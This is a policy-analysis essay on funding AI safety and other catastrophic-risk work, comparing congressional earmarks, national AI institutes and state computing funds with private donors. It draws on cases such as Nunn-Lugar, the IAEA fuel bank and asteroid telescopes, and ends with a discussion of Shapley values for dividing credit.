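Several projects with "safe" or "trustworthy" AI in their names have won earmarks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* lists the final earmarks for fiscal 2026, including $1.5 million for a Center of Excellence in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Grand Valley State University in Michigan got $1,031,000 for a Trustworthy AI Consortium. Michigan Technological University got $2 million for safe and secure AI in manufacturing, and the University of Tulsa got $3 million for "cooperative and secure" AI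 in physical systems.

These four add up to about $7.5 million, less than 2% of what NIST had for earmarks that year. None has catastrophic risk in its title, and "trustworthy AI" can cover anything from a chatbot's accuracy to the software on a factory floor. The closest match is $772,700 for an AI Assurance & Safety Testbed at Rutgers University in Newark, requested by LaMonica McIver, a Democrat. It is in the House Appropriations Committee's list for fiscal 2027, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026). A testbed could help researchers study dangerous systems, but this one could equally well be for checking hospital software.

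The committee seems to have set a standard amount for each Democratic request, whatever the project. In the House list, $772,700 appears repeatedly, always beside a Democrat's name, and no Democrat acting alone got more than $773,900 for a NIST project. Republicans, who held the majority, got as much as $4.2 million. When the Republican Mario Diaz-Balart and the Democrat Jared Moskowitz backed the same project at a Florida university, it got $4,972,700, which is exactly $4.2 million plus $772,700.

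Senior politicians also tend to secure more money. Roll Call's *Republicans, appropriators dominate House earmarks* (2025) found that Ken Calvert, a senior Republican on the Appropriations Committee, had secured $67.3 million for 15 projects in a single bill. His projects averaged $4.5 million, compared with about $1.6 million for all projects in the bill. Kentucky, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma got the most money per person because their members held powerful positions.

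The lists also suggest what the candidates backed by AI safety donors could do with their seats. In fiscal 2026 Nancy Pelosi, whose seat Scott Wiener will take in January, got $1,031,000 for a computing centre at the University of California, San Francisco. Jerry Nadler, whose seat Alex Bores tried to win, has $772,700 in the House list for fiscal 2027 for a cluster of AI chips at Cornell Tech. Bores would have needed about 25 earmarks of that size to match the $19 million that outside groups spent supporting him, which is another reason to judge such a campaign by the laws it might lead to.

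### A $3 million request, step by step

Suppose a House Democrat wants $3 million in fiscal 2027 for a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in her district.

| Date | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2026 | The committee opens for requests | The laboratory isn't a university and can't find one to receive the money |
| 19 March | She includes it among her 20 requests | Hospitals, colleges and police departments want the same places |
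| 27 March | She posts the request and a signed statement of no financial interest | Her brother turns out to own part of the laboratory's building |
| 13 May | The committee approves the bill | It cuts the $3 million to $772,700 |
| After 1 October | Congress passes a final bill and the president signs it | Congress extends the old budget for the whole year and drops every earmark |
| Early 2027 or later | The university applies to NIST for the money | NIST finds that the planned costs break its rules |

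A member of Congress can request this funding only for a laboratory in her area. Several of the best-known AI safety groups, including MIRI and Redwood, are in Berkeley, and most members have no such group to help. Berkeley's own representative, Lateefah Simon, used her NIST requests in fiscal 2026 for a children's blood disorder centre and for equipment at a local health sciences university. A member also has to show that the community supports her project, for example with letters from local leaders or newspaper editorials. This is harder for research that would mostly benefit people outside the district than for a hospital.

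A senator can help our member get a larger grant. In fiscal 2026 Sharice Davids, a Kansas Democrat, and the Republican senator Jerry Moran both requested money for a manufacturing project at Kansas State University, which got $5 million. Our member would have to find her senator early, since Senate requests for this bill were due on 9 April. She can't count on adding the project during the final negotiations, because a rule lets senators object to any earmark in the final bill that was in neither chamber's version (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Reforms and Regulations for Congressionally Directed Spending in Fiscal Year 2027*).

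Even a well-prepared earmark request can fail because of an unrelated budget dispute. Congress did not agree on full spending bills for fiscal 2025 and extended the previous budget instead, so nobody received an earmark that year, according to ACCT's *Appropriations Priorities*. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) reports total earmarks of $222.8 million in fiscal 2024, none in 2025 and $405.3 million in 2026. A laboratory that relied on an earmark to hire staff in 2024 would have needed another way to pay them in 2025.

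After the president signs the bill, the recipient still has to apply to the agency, according to the Office of Sen. Kaine's *Guidance for FY27 Congressionally Directed Spending Requests*. The fiscal 2026 bill became law in January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, and in March White House officials were still reviewing NIST's spending plan. So the laboratory would probably wait at least a year after the member's request to receive the money. By contrast, Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's new institute in 12 days.

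There are also limits on how earmarked money can be spent. In fiscal 2026, Senate earmarks through NIST could pay for equipment, initial salaries and a limited amount of contracting, according to Sen. Booker's office. The House won't fund a project for more than one year at a time. An earmark might therefore pay for a laboratory's computers, but it's a poor way to pay researchers for five years.

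We can put a rough value on the attempt. Suppose the committee accepts the request with a probability of 60%, a number I have no strong evidence for—

though it seems plausible for a project at the top of a member's list. Congress has passed earmarks in four of the five fiscal years from 2022 to 2026, so we can put the chance of a final bill at 80%. If the university charges overheads at 50% of research costs, a $772,700 earmark leaves about $515,000 for the research itself. The expected amount is then:

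0.6 × 0.8 × $515,000 = about $247,000

If the project that lost its place would have done a third as much good per dollar, the net gain is about $165,000. That is two and a half times what the well-paid professional gives in a year, and it takes one of the member's 20 requests and some staff time. A Republican who could get the full $3 million would achieve almost four times as much. Either sum would be very small for the billionaire foundation described earlier.

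An easier option for the member is to ask for more money for the government's own AI safety work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asks House appropriators to fund NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. The signatories include the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon University. Supporting a request like this takes an afternoon and doesn't use up one of the member's 20 projects. CAISI gets $10 million a year, so making a doubling of its budget 2.5 percentage points more likely would add an expected $250,000, about as much as the earmark. An ordinary member probably can't do that alone, but someone on the Appropriations Committee might. However, CAISI would spend the money on its own work, and the laboratory might get none of it.

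### What lobbying brings in, and what earmarks buy

Universities have pursued earmarks for decades, so there is some evidence on how well this works. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), by the economists John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman, compared what universities spent on lobbying in the late 1990s with the earmarks they received. Each dollar of lobbying brought in an average of $20 to $36 for a university whose representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee, and $11 to $17 for one whose senator sat on the Senate Appropriations Committee. For universities with neither, the return was close to zero.

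On the House figures, $100,000 of lobbying by a laboratory whose representative sits on the relevant committee would bring in at least $2 million. But this is an average return, and De Figueiredo and Silverman couldn't rule out that universities with a member on the committees were already lobbying until an extra dollar brought in only a dollar. A laboratory lobbying for the first time might do much better than that, while a university that already has a team of lobbyists probably wouldn't. The data also predate the caps and disclosure rules that Congress introduced.

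The committee's influence over funding is the most useful finding for comparing politicians with donors. An appropriator can request the money without a donor, whereas a donor who pays for lobbying needs an appropriator to respond to it.

The economist A. Abigail Payne found in *Do US Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?* (2002) that earmarks led universities to publish more papers, but that other researchers cited each paper less often, which suggests that the research was worse. We would expect this if expert reviewers are better than legislators at choosing research. It may also be partly because universities use earmarks to build up weak departments, in which case the benefits could come too late for the study to detect.

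Someone who wants to fund AI safety could reply that reviewers are bad at judging new fields. A government panel would probably have rejected MATS when it was still a students' side project. That's a fair reason not to rely only on peer review, but it supports donors more than earmarks, because a legislator usually knows less about the field than the reviewers do and has to favour projects near her voters.

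### Starting a public institute

Heads of government can create a new organisation instead of funding an existing one. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. Few donors had ever committed that much to AI safety at once, and a backbencher could not have done so. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

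The institute has survived two changes of prime minister, though its budget has stopped growing. It got £66 million in 2025–26. DSIT (2025), the science department's spending plan, allocates it £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, enough to maintain its current work. With inflation at 2% a year, the final £60 million would be worth about £57 million in 2026–27 prices.

A science minister who wanted to expand the organisation wouldn't need a new law. Doubling its budget would take another £60 million a year, or about 0.65% of what the department plans to give UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, in 2026–27. The department says it can move money away from programmes that underspend or do worse than expected. If the money would have done a third as much good at UKRI, the net gain would be equivalent to giving the organisation £40 million a year.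 That's 800 times what the well-paid professional gives, but only about a twentieth of the billionaire foundation's £770 million.

The institute contributes more than its budget suggests, because it can do things a private laboratory of the same size couldn't. It tests leading models before companies release them, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both credited the institute with finding weaknesses in recent models. A donor could hire the same researchers but couldn't give them the same standing in government.

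The institute also funds outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million, offers grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Outside laboratories can apply for either, but the institute and its reviewers choose who gets the money, so a minister who set up such a scheme to help one group could easily see the money go to competing groups.

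Anthropic and Amazon are among the Alignment Project's backers, so the institute funds research jointly with companies whose systems it may have to evaluate. Their support lets it fund more research, and doesn't mean it will evaluate them leniently. But public money alone doesn't solve the independence problem faced by groups like METR, which refuses money from AI companies.

The British government also funds AI safety through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious research that might fail. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million to develop ways of proving mathematically that an AI system will stay within safe limits. ARIA lets its programme directors choose their subjects, and Parliament gave ministers very little power over individual projects in the law that created the agency. This allowed David Dalrymple, the researcher who designed Safeguarded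 AI, to direct more money to AI safety than almost any MP could, without standing for election. ARIA's total budget is due to rise from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30, but nothing requires its directors to spend more of it on safety.

### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023, under President Biden. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its budget at $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, about an eighth of the British institute's. In fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, 40 times as much for members' local projects as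 for CAISI.

This isn't because legislators oppose CAISI. Jay Obernolte, the Republican with a master's degree in AI, has sponsored a bill to make it permanent and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported it, and President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agrees that CAISI could use more resources.

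If Obernolte gets the $100 million, he will have helped to add $90 million a year, about 117 times the standard Democratic earmark. He would share the credit with many others, and even the smaller bill only permits the spending, so the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year. But his example suggests that an expert legislator should usually work on an agency's whole budget instead of on funding for one laboratory.

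Money wouldn't protect CAISI from the White House. In April 2026 the administration removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence even on the government's decision to restrict two of Anthropic's models, although it seems to have tested at least one of them. A law that makes the centre permanent would stop a president from simply closing it, but he could still ignore its advice. A privately funded laboratory has less access to the government but more freedom to publish.

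### State money for computing

State legislators can also set up research funds. Wiener's SB 53 included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers access to the kind of hardware that AI companies own. He first proposed it in SB 1047 in February 2024. SB 53 provided no money for the cluster. It requires a group of experts to design one and report by January 2027, and even that requirement takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

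New York moved faster with Empire AI, a computing centre shared by the state's universities. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024, and the legislature agreed to fund it that spring. It started with more than $400 million, up to $275 million of it from the state and the rest from universities and private donors. New York was faster partly because Hochul controls much of the state's budget process, whereas Wiener was one of 120 legislators and needed the approval of a governor who had vetoed his idea once.

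Neither project is mainly about existential risk. Researchers could use a public cluster to study how AI systems deceive people, but others could use the same chips to make AI more capable. A politician who wants to pay for safety research would have to reserve part of the computing time for it and trust a committee of academics to decide which projects qualify.

### Favourites and conflicts of interest

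British ministers can fund a named organisation quickly by issuing a written order called a ministerial direction. Each department's most senior official, the permanent secretary, answers to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to make a grant that the official considers poor value, the official must ask for a direction. The minister can then go ahead, but has to take responsibility for the decision in public.

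In June 2015, the ministers Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock ordered Richard Heaton, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, to give another £3 million to Kids Company, a well-connected London charity for vulnerable children. The charity had already received more than £40 million of public money. Heaton had advised against the grant because he doubted that it would be good value. The ministers argued that the charity had a plan to restructure and that its sudden closure would harm the children. Kids Company received the money on 30 July and closed six days later.

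The ministers made an unwise decision, but they were also unlucky. News of a police investigation into alleged abuse broke that same week, and a philanthropist who had promised to match the grant pulled out. The police later closed the case without charging anyone, and a High Court judge said in 2021 that the charity might have survived without the allegations. But Heaton had objected before any of this happened, and the ministers chose to rely on the charity's promises even though they had good information about its finances.

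An AI safety laboratory could fail as Kids Company did. It might have a charismatic founder, a frightening account of what would happen without it, and results that few officials can assess. A minister who believed that AI might soon kill everyone could easily dismiss value-for-money objections as bureaucratic. Donors make this mistake too, but they mostly lose their own money, whereas a minister who funds a bad laboratory loses public money and may make it harder for later ministers to fund a good one.

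The American rules are narrower, and require each member who requests an earmark to certify that neither she nor her parents, siblings, children, spouse or parents-in-law have a financial interest in it. This would probably rule out a request for a laboratory that employs her husband, but it wouldn't rule out one for a laboratory run by her closest friends or campaign donors. The House Ethics Committee doesn't generally treat campaign contributions as a financial interest.

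That gap matters because many of the field's researchers, donors and political advisers know each other. If Bores had won and then requested an earmark for a laboratory where some of his donors from AI companies had gone to work, the request could have been legal and still looked like a reward for their donations. He could have avoided this by seeking money for AI safety research in general and letting independent reviewers choose the recipient, though they might have chosen a different organisation.

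## What other catastrophic risks show about donors and politicians together

So far we've mostly compared politicians and donors as alternatives, with exchange rates such as 2,200 backbenchers to one billionaire foundation. These rates are useful if one can substitute for the other, but they can be badly misleading if a project needs both, because a small grant or a single sponsor may be the last thing missing. We can't learn much about this from AI policy because it is too new, but donors and politicians have worked on nuclear weapons, asteroids and pandemics for much longer.

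### Securing the Soviet arsenal

In August 1991, Senator Sam Nunn went to Moscow to meet the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, shortly after a failed coup against him. Nunn, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. He came home convinced that the Soviet Union might lose control of its 27,000 nuclear weapons and that the United States should pay to help secure them. He and Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent House committee, wrote a plan that combined this funding with humanitarian aid. The White House gave them little support, many colleagues disliked sending aid to Moscow, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in mid-November.

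Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, reconstructs how the idea recovered within two weeks. On 19 November David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, brought three researchers to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. One of them, Ashton Carter of Harvard, had just finished a study of how Soviet control over the weapons could break down. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' aides, and two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend $500 million of its own budget on the problem. The US president signed the bill on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

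Nunn was the first to pursue a law, but the foundations had started much earlier. Carnegie had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years for related research. Carnegie then paid for the project that produced Carter's study. Both foundations also funded seminars where legislators met experts, so Nunn and Lugar already knew some of the researchers. A former member of Carter's team thought Congress might have had nothing to put in a bill without the study, and that the study would never have led to a law without the senators. The former team member also thought the researchers and senators might not have met without those earlier contacts.

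Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) presents the law as a result of the study. The timing seems to support this, since the same Congress rejected one plan before Carter's briefing and passed another after it, but other things also changed in those two weeks. Lugar's support made the plan bipartisan, and the new bill was narrower. Four Soviet visitors, including a deputy minister for atomic energy, had also just been in Washington asking for help storing and dismantling the weapons. The senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed something like it without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast.

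The law started a programme that lasted for decades. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed it, says the programme received $400 million in its first year. The Defense Department requested $519 million for fiscal 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. If annual spending stayed between those two figures for all 22 years, the department spent roughly $9 billion to $11 billion in total.

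The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists 7,616 deactivated warheads, 926 destroyed long-range missiles and 33 destroyed missile submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited some of the largest arsenals in the world, gave up all their nuclear weapons. We can't credit the programme with all of this, because Moscow had already agreed by treaty to reduce its arsenal. American help may also have freed Russian money for newer weapons. But a country that has agreed to dismantle a missile can still lack the money to do it safely, as the Soviet visitors had said.

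No foundation could have replaced the senators here, because even a donor with $10 billion couldn't have negotiated access to Russian missile bases. A senator could more easily have replaced the foundations, for instance by asking the Pentagon or a national laboratory for a study. But a study takes time, and Congress was about to adjourn for the year. The foundations were useful largely because they had paid for the work before any politician needed it.

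Their grants also helped people who later worked on the problem directly. William Perry, another researcher at the 19 November meeting, became secretary of defense under President Clinton, and Carter ran the programme as an assistant secretary. In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Carter, Perry and Hamburg. After the trip, Congress let the programme fund housing for officers who had lost their jobs when the weapons were removed.

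### Nunn without a vote

Nunn left the Senate in 1997. In 2001 he and Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that Turner funded. Nunn no longer had any say over the Pentagon's budget, but he still had his contacts and reputation.

One of NTI's first projects involved a poorly guarded research reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade. It held about 45 kilograms of fresh, highly enriched uranium, enough for at least two nuclear bombs. The uranium was in 6,000 rods, which were easier for a thief to move than used fuel (RFE/RL, 2002). The American government wanted to send the uranium to Russia, but the Yugoslav government wouldn't release it without help shutting down the reactor and dealing with 2.4 tons of used fuel. The State Department had no authority to pay for that help (Arms Control Association, *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia*).

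NTI offered up to $5 million for the clean-up, and in August 2002 the uranium left for Russia. The State Department spent nearly $3 million on the operation, according to UPI (2002). The department's spokesman said in *Project Vinca* (Reeker, 2002) that NTI's contribution had enabled the parties to agree.

In this case the governments acted first but stalled, and a small amount of private money let them continue. Only governments could fly weapons-grade uranium across borders, and only Russia had offered to take it. NTI could pay for something the State Department couldn't. A politician could also have solved the problem by getting Congress to change the department's powers, but probably not that year. Without NTI, the uranium would probably have stayed at Vinča until someone found another way to pay. It might have been safe there, though Belgrade had been through a war and a revolution in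 the previous three years.

The rest of the clean-up depended mostly on public money. According to figures from NS Energy, repackaging and removing the used fuel later cost about $41 million. NTI paid $5 million (12%), and the European Community and Serbia each paid about $11 million.

NTI's next big project, a shared reserve of nuclear fuel, began with the donor. Countries with nuclear power stations sometimes want to enrich their own uranium in case foreign suppliers cut them off, but a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. A shared reserve would give them less reason to build such plants. In March 2005 Nunn phoned the investor Warren Buffett to ask for $50 million to start one. Buffett agreed, if the rest of the world put in twice as much, according to BuzzFeed News' *The World’s First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*. The International Atomic Energy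 Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also had to approve the reserve.

When NTI announced the pledge in September 2006, Buffett called the fuel bank "inherently a governmental responsibility", as Rediff (2006) reported. He hoped his money would help governments act. By the time Kuwait joined, the total had reached about $157 million, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Warren E. Buffett*, so governments had promised about $107 million. The table shows what each government added. Most of the amounts come from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Applauds EU Contribution to IAEA Fuel Bank* (2008).

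| Government | Contribution | Governments' total without it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $50 million | $57 million |
| European Union | €25 million (about $32 million) | $75 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million | $97 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million | $97 million |
| Norway | $5 million | $102 million |

Each dollar Buffett gave drew in just over two dollars of public money. That is good leverage, though some of those governments might otherwise have spent the money on other ways to stop nuclear weapons spreading. The bank was also slow to open. The IAEA's board approved it in 2010, and *Warren Buffett Backs Nuclear Fuel Bank In Kazakhstan* (Welna, 2017) reported its opening 11 years after the pledge. A donor who makes a gift conditional on government action gives up much of the speed that makes donors useful.

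Governments had discussed shared fuel supplies for decades without building an international fuel bank, so the bank probably wouldn't exist without Buffett's offer. It also depends on governments, because the IAEA owns and runs it and Kazakhstan hosts it. It is much less clear whether the bank has made the world safer, because Iran, the country many people had in mind in 2006, kept enriching its own uranium.

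### Two ways to pay for an asteroid telescope

In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of the asteroids and comets over 140 metres wide that come near the Earth. According to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*, astronomers have found fewer than half of the roughly 25,000 such asteroids. So the order has led to many discoveries, but NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin.

NASA relied on ground-based telescopes, which are poor at detecting dark asteroids and any that approach from the direction of the Sun. A heat-sensing telescope in space would do better, but the order to search didn't include money for one. Scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed a telescope called NEOCam, which had to compete with more than two dozen other missions for a place in a programme that capped costs at $450 million, according to Nature (2015). It was one of five finalists, but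 NASA chose two others.

NEOCam became NEO Surveyor, which NASA is now building. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, estimates its lifetime cost at $1.595 billion and gives June 2028 as the committed launch date, though the team has been aiming for September 2027. The project is still within budget but has little money in reserve, and problems with the detectors and a test chamber have used up some of the spare time in its schedule. Once launched, it should take five years to examine at least two-thirds of the larger asteroids. Even if it launches in September 2027, it will finish about 12 years after the original deadline.

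In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced a space telescope called Sentinel, which it expected to cost $450 million and planned to pay for with donations. NASA agreed to let B612 use its deep-space antennas and to help analyse the results. But B612's total revenue was about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, and it spent most of that on salaries and other costs. At $1.6 million a year, raising the money would have taken about 280 years, even if B612 had spent nothing on anything else. Sentinel never flew, and SpaceNews reports that NASA ended the agreement in August 2015 because B612 had missed its milestones.

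Politicians did far more than donors in this case. Congress acted first, and its order gave NASA's scientists a reason to keep asking for a telescope after they lost the competition. We'd probably have found about as many asteroids without B612. Astronomers would still have looked for them if Congress hadn't acted, but it's hard to see who would have paid $1.6 billion. Sentinel might well have gone over its $450 million budget too, given how its rival's cost rose.

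Donors weren't necessarily wrong to ignore Sentinel. A 140-metre asteroid could devastate a region but wouldn't end civilisation, and by 2011 NASA had found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. On Ord's estimates, all natural risks together are tiny next to the risk from AI, so a donor who wanted to reduce existential risk had better uses for $450 million. A billionaire could have paid for the whole telescope, so the lack of funding shows that donors didn't want to pay for it, not that they couldn't.

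B612's spokeswoman said the foundation had announced its Sentinel telescope only because nobody else was solving the problem, and that it would support anyone who did. That attitude is sensible for a donor whose project overlaps with a government's. If NASA was going to build a similar telescope a few years later, a private one would only have brought the benefits forward by those few years.

### The pandemic plan that Congress didn't fund

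In September 2021, while Covid-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House published a plan to prepare for the next pandemic. It would have cost about $65 billion over seven to ten years, including $24 billion for vaccines. Officials compared the plan to the Apollo programme. One aim was to design, test and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

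The plan had support from both politicians and donors. President Biden's party controlled both chambers of Congress. Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group that Sam Bankman-Fried funded and his brother Gabe ran, campaigned for the money, and Carrick Flynn promised to champion the plan if elected. The administration hoped to get the first $15 billion through Biden's large package of social and climate spending. House Democrats cut that sum heavily, and the package then failed in an evenly divided Senate. In 2022 Biden asked for about $88 billion over five years. Congress didn't approve that either, though it did fund some smaller programmes and changes to the public health agencies.

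Nunn and Lugar had an easier task. They asked for $500 million, less than a hundredth of the pandemic plan's cost, and took it from money the Pentagon already had. Their bill had a sponsor from each party and wasn't tied to anything as divisive as Biden's package. Soviet control over the weapons was also visibly breaking down, whereas by 2022 many voters and politicians wanted to stop thinking about pandemics.

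Donors couldn't have made up the difference. Spread over ten years, the plan would have cost $6.5 billion a year. Coefficient's biosecurity grants have grown a lot since then, but in 2026 they still come to only a little over 2% of that amount. Only a government could have bought vaccines for a whole country or made its regulators approve them faster. Private money was more useful for lobbying, which agencies can't pay for, and for early research that no agency had asked for. Congress would probably have done much the same without the lobbyists, and they had a $65 billion plan to lobby for only because of the White House.

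A donor and sympathetic politicians together aren't always enough. In 2021 they were still a few senators short, and neither Bankman-Fried's money nor one new House member could supply them.

### Dividing the credit

The fuel bank shows that adding up the counterfactual impact of everyone involved in a joint project can count the same money more than once. Without Kuwait's $10 million, the governments' total would have been $97 million, too little to release Buffett's $50 million. On this measure, Kuwait can claim the whole $50 million as well as its own gift. The United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates can make the same claim, which adds up to $200 million of credit for $50 million. Norway can't claim any of Buffett's money, because the others had raised enough without it.

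A simpler invented example has one donor and one politician. The donor alone would achieve 2 units of good, say by paying for research that few people read. The politician alone would achieve 1, with a badly informed law. Together they would achieve 9. Without the donor, the total falls from 9 to 1, so her counterfactual impact is 8. Without the politician, it falls to 2, so his is 7. Their counterfactual impacts add up to 15, which is more than the 9 they achieve together.

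Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a method from game theory that avoids this. Each partner's Shapley value is the amount they add when they join the project, averaged over every possible order in which the partners could join one at a time.

| Order | Donor adds | Politician adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor joins first | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Politician joins first | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 4 | 9 |

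Each partner gets credit for what they could have achieved alone, plus half of the 6 extra units that come from working together. The shares always add up to the total. Two people who contribute equally get the same credit, and someone who never adds anything gets none.

Shapley values also correct the opposite mistake of giving people too little credit. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of a half. If two senators would each have sponsored the same bill without the other, we can likewise give each half the credit.

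With more people, Shapley values give most of the credit to whoever is hardest to replace. Suppose a bill needs a senator to sponsor it and a donor to pay for the research behind it, and one senator and three donors are willing. If we line up all four at random, the senator completes the pair unless he comes first, so he gets three-quarters of the credit and each donor gets a twelfth. With three senators and one donor, the donor would get three-quarters. Sempere finds the same split between an employer and three equally good job applicants. So whether a politician or a donor does more by this measure can change when more politicians or donors are willing to help, even if nobody's powers change.

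The choice of method can also change what people should do. Suppose our donor could leave and do 6 units of good on a project of her own, and the politician could do 5 elsewhere. If they compare counterfactual impacts, both stay, because the total would fall from 9 to 7 if only one of them left. If the donor left, for example, the politician would achieve 1 and she would achieve 6. But if both left, they would achieve 11. Shapley values give the better answer here, because the donor's 5 and the politician's 4 are both less than they could achieve elsewhere.

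However, suppose the politician has already passed his law and can't take his work back. The total will be 9 if the donor funds the research and 7 if she leaves. She should stay, even though going by her Shapley value, she would still leave. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls Shapley values the "indisputably correct" way to handle cooperation, which goes too far. They work well when people are planning together or sharing out credit afterwards. Someone who already knows what everyone else will do should decide by the difference she can make.

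Shapley values also depend on whom we count as a separate partner. If Carnegie, Carter, Nunn, Lugar and the Soviet visitors were all essential in 1991, each gets a fifth of the credit. If we treat the two senators as a team, Carnegie's share rises to a quarter, although it did nothing more. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's credit falls from 250,000 extra people vaccinated to about 45,000 when he splits the government it worked with into ten agencies.

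We don't have numbers like 2, 1 and 9 for real cases. For 1991, we would need to know what Carter's study and Nunn would each have achieved without the other. Soskis's best guess is that Nunn might have got a similar law later. The foundations would deserve little credit if that delay had been harmless, but a great deal if someone had stolen a warhead in the meantime.

### The trouble with remembered successes

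People still tell the story of Nunn and Lugar because it went well. They would have less reason to write about a foundation that paid for a good study and a meeting with two senators who then did nothing. Soskis wrote his account for funders who wanted to learn what philanthropy could achieve, and much of his evidence comes from the senators, the researchers and Carnegie. They know what happened because they took part, but they also have reasons to be generous to one another.

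We know about Steve Stedman's failed attempt to set up an international panel on biotechnology, but there must be many more failures that left no record. If 19 other grants the size of MacArthur's $5 million failed for each one that helped to produce a law like Nunn and Lugar's, each success cost $100 million. That is still only about 1% of what the Pentagon went on to spend, so funding research before politicians need it could be worthwhile even if most grants fail. But it wouldn't be worthwhile if only one grant in a thousand succeeded, and we can't tell from the famous cases whether the success rate is closer to that or to one in 20.

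Soskis suggested adding up everything that Carnegie and MacArthur spent on nuclear security in the 1980s and 1990s, which would be a start. When he wrote, he had looked at only a few years of Carnegie's annual reports. Even with a full total, success would be hard to measure, because it means that something didn't happen. Although we can count dismantled missiles, we don't know how many bombs thieves would have built from the uranium at Vinča.

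These cases may also make cooperation look easier than it will be with AI. The Soviet government asked for help with its weapons, and no American company stood to lose much if they were dismantled. No industry lobbies against asteroid defense. A senator who wants to restrict AI has to deal with some of the richest companies in the world, and many of the donors who could support her efforts own shares in those companies.
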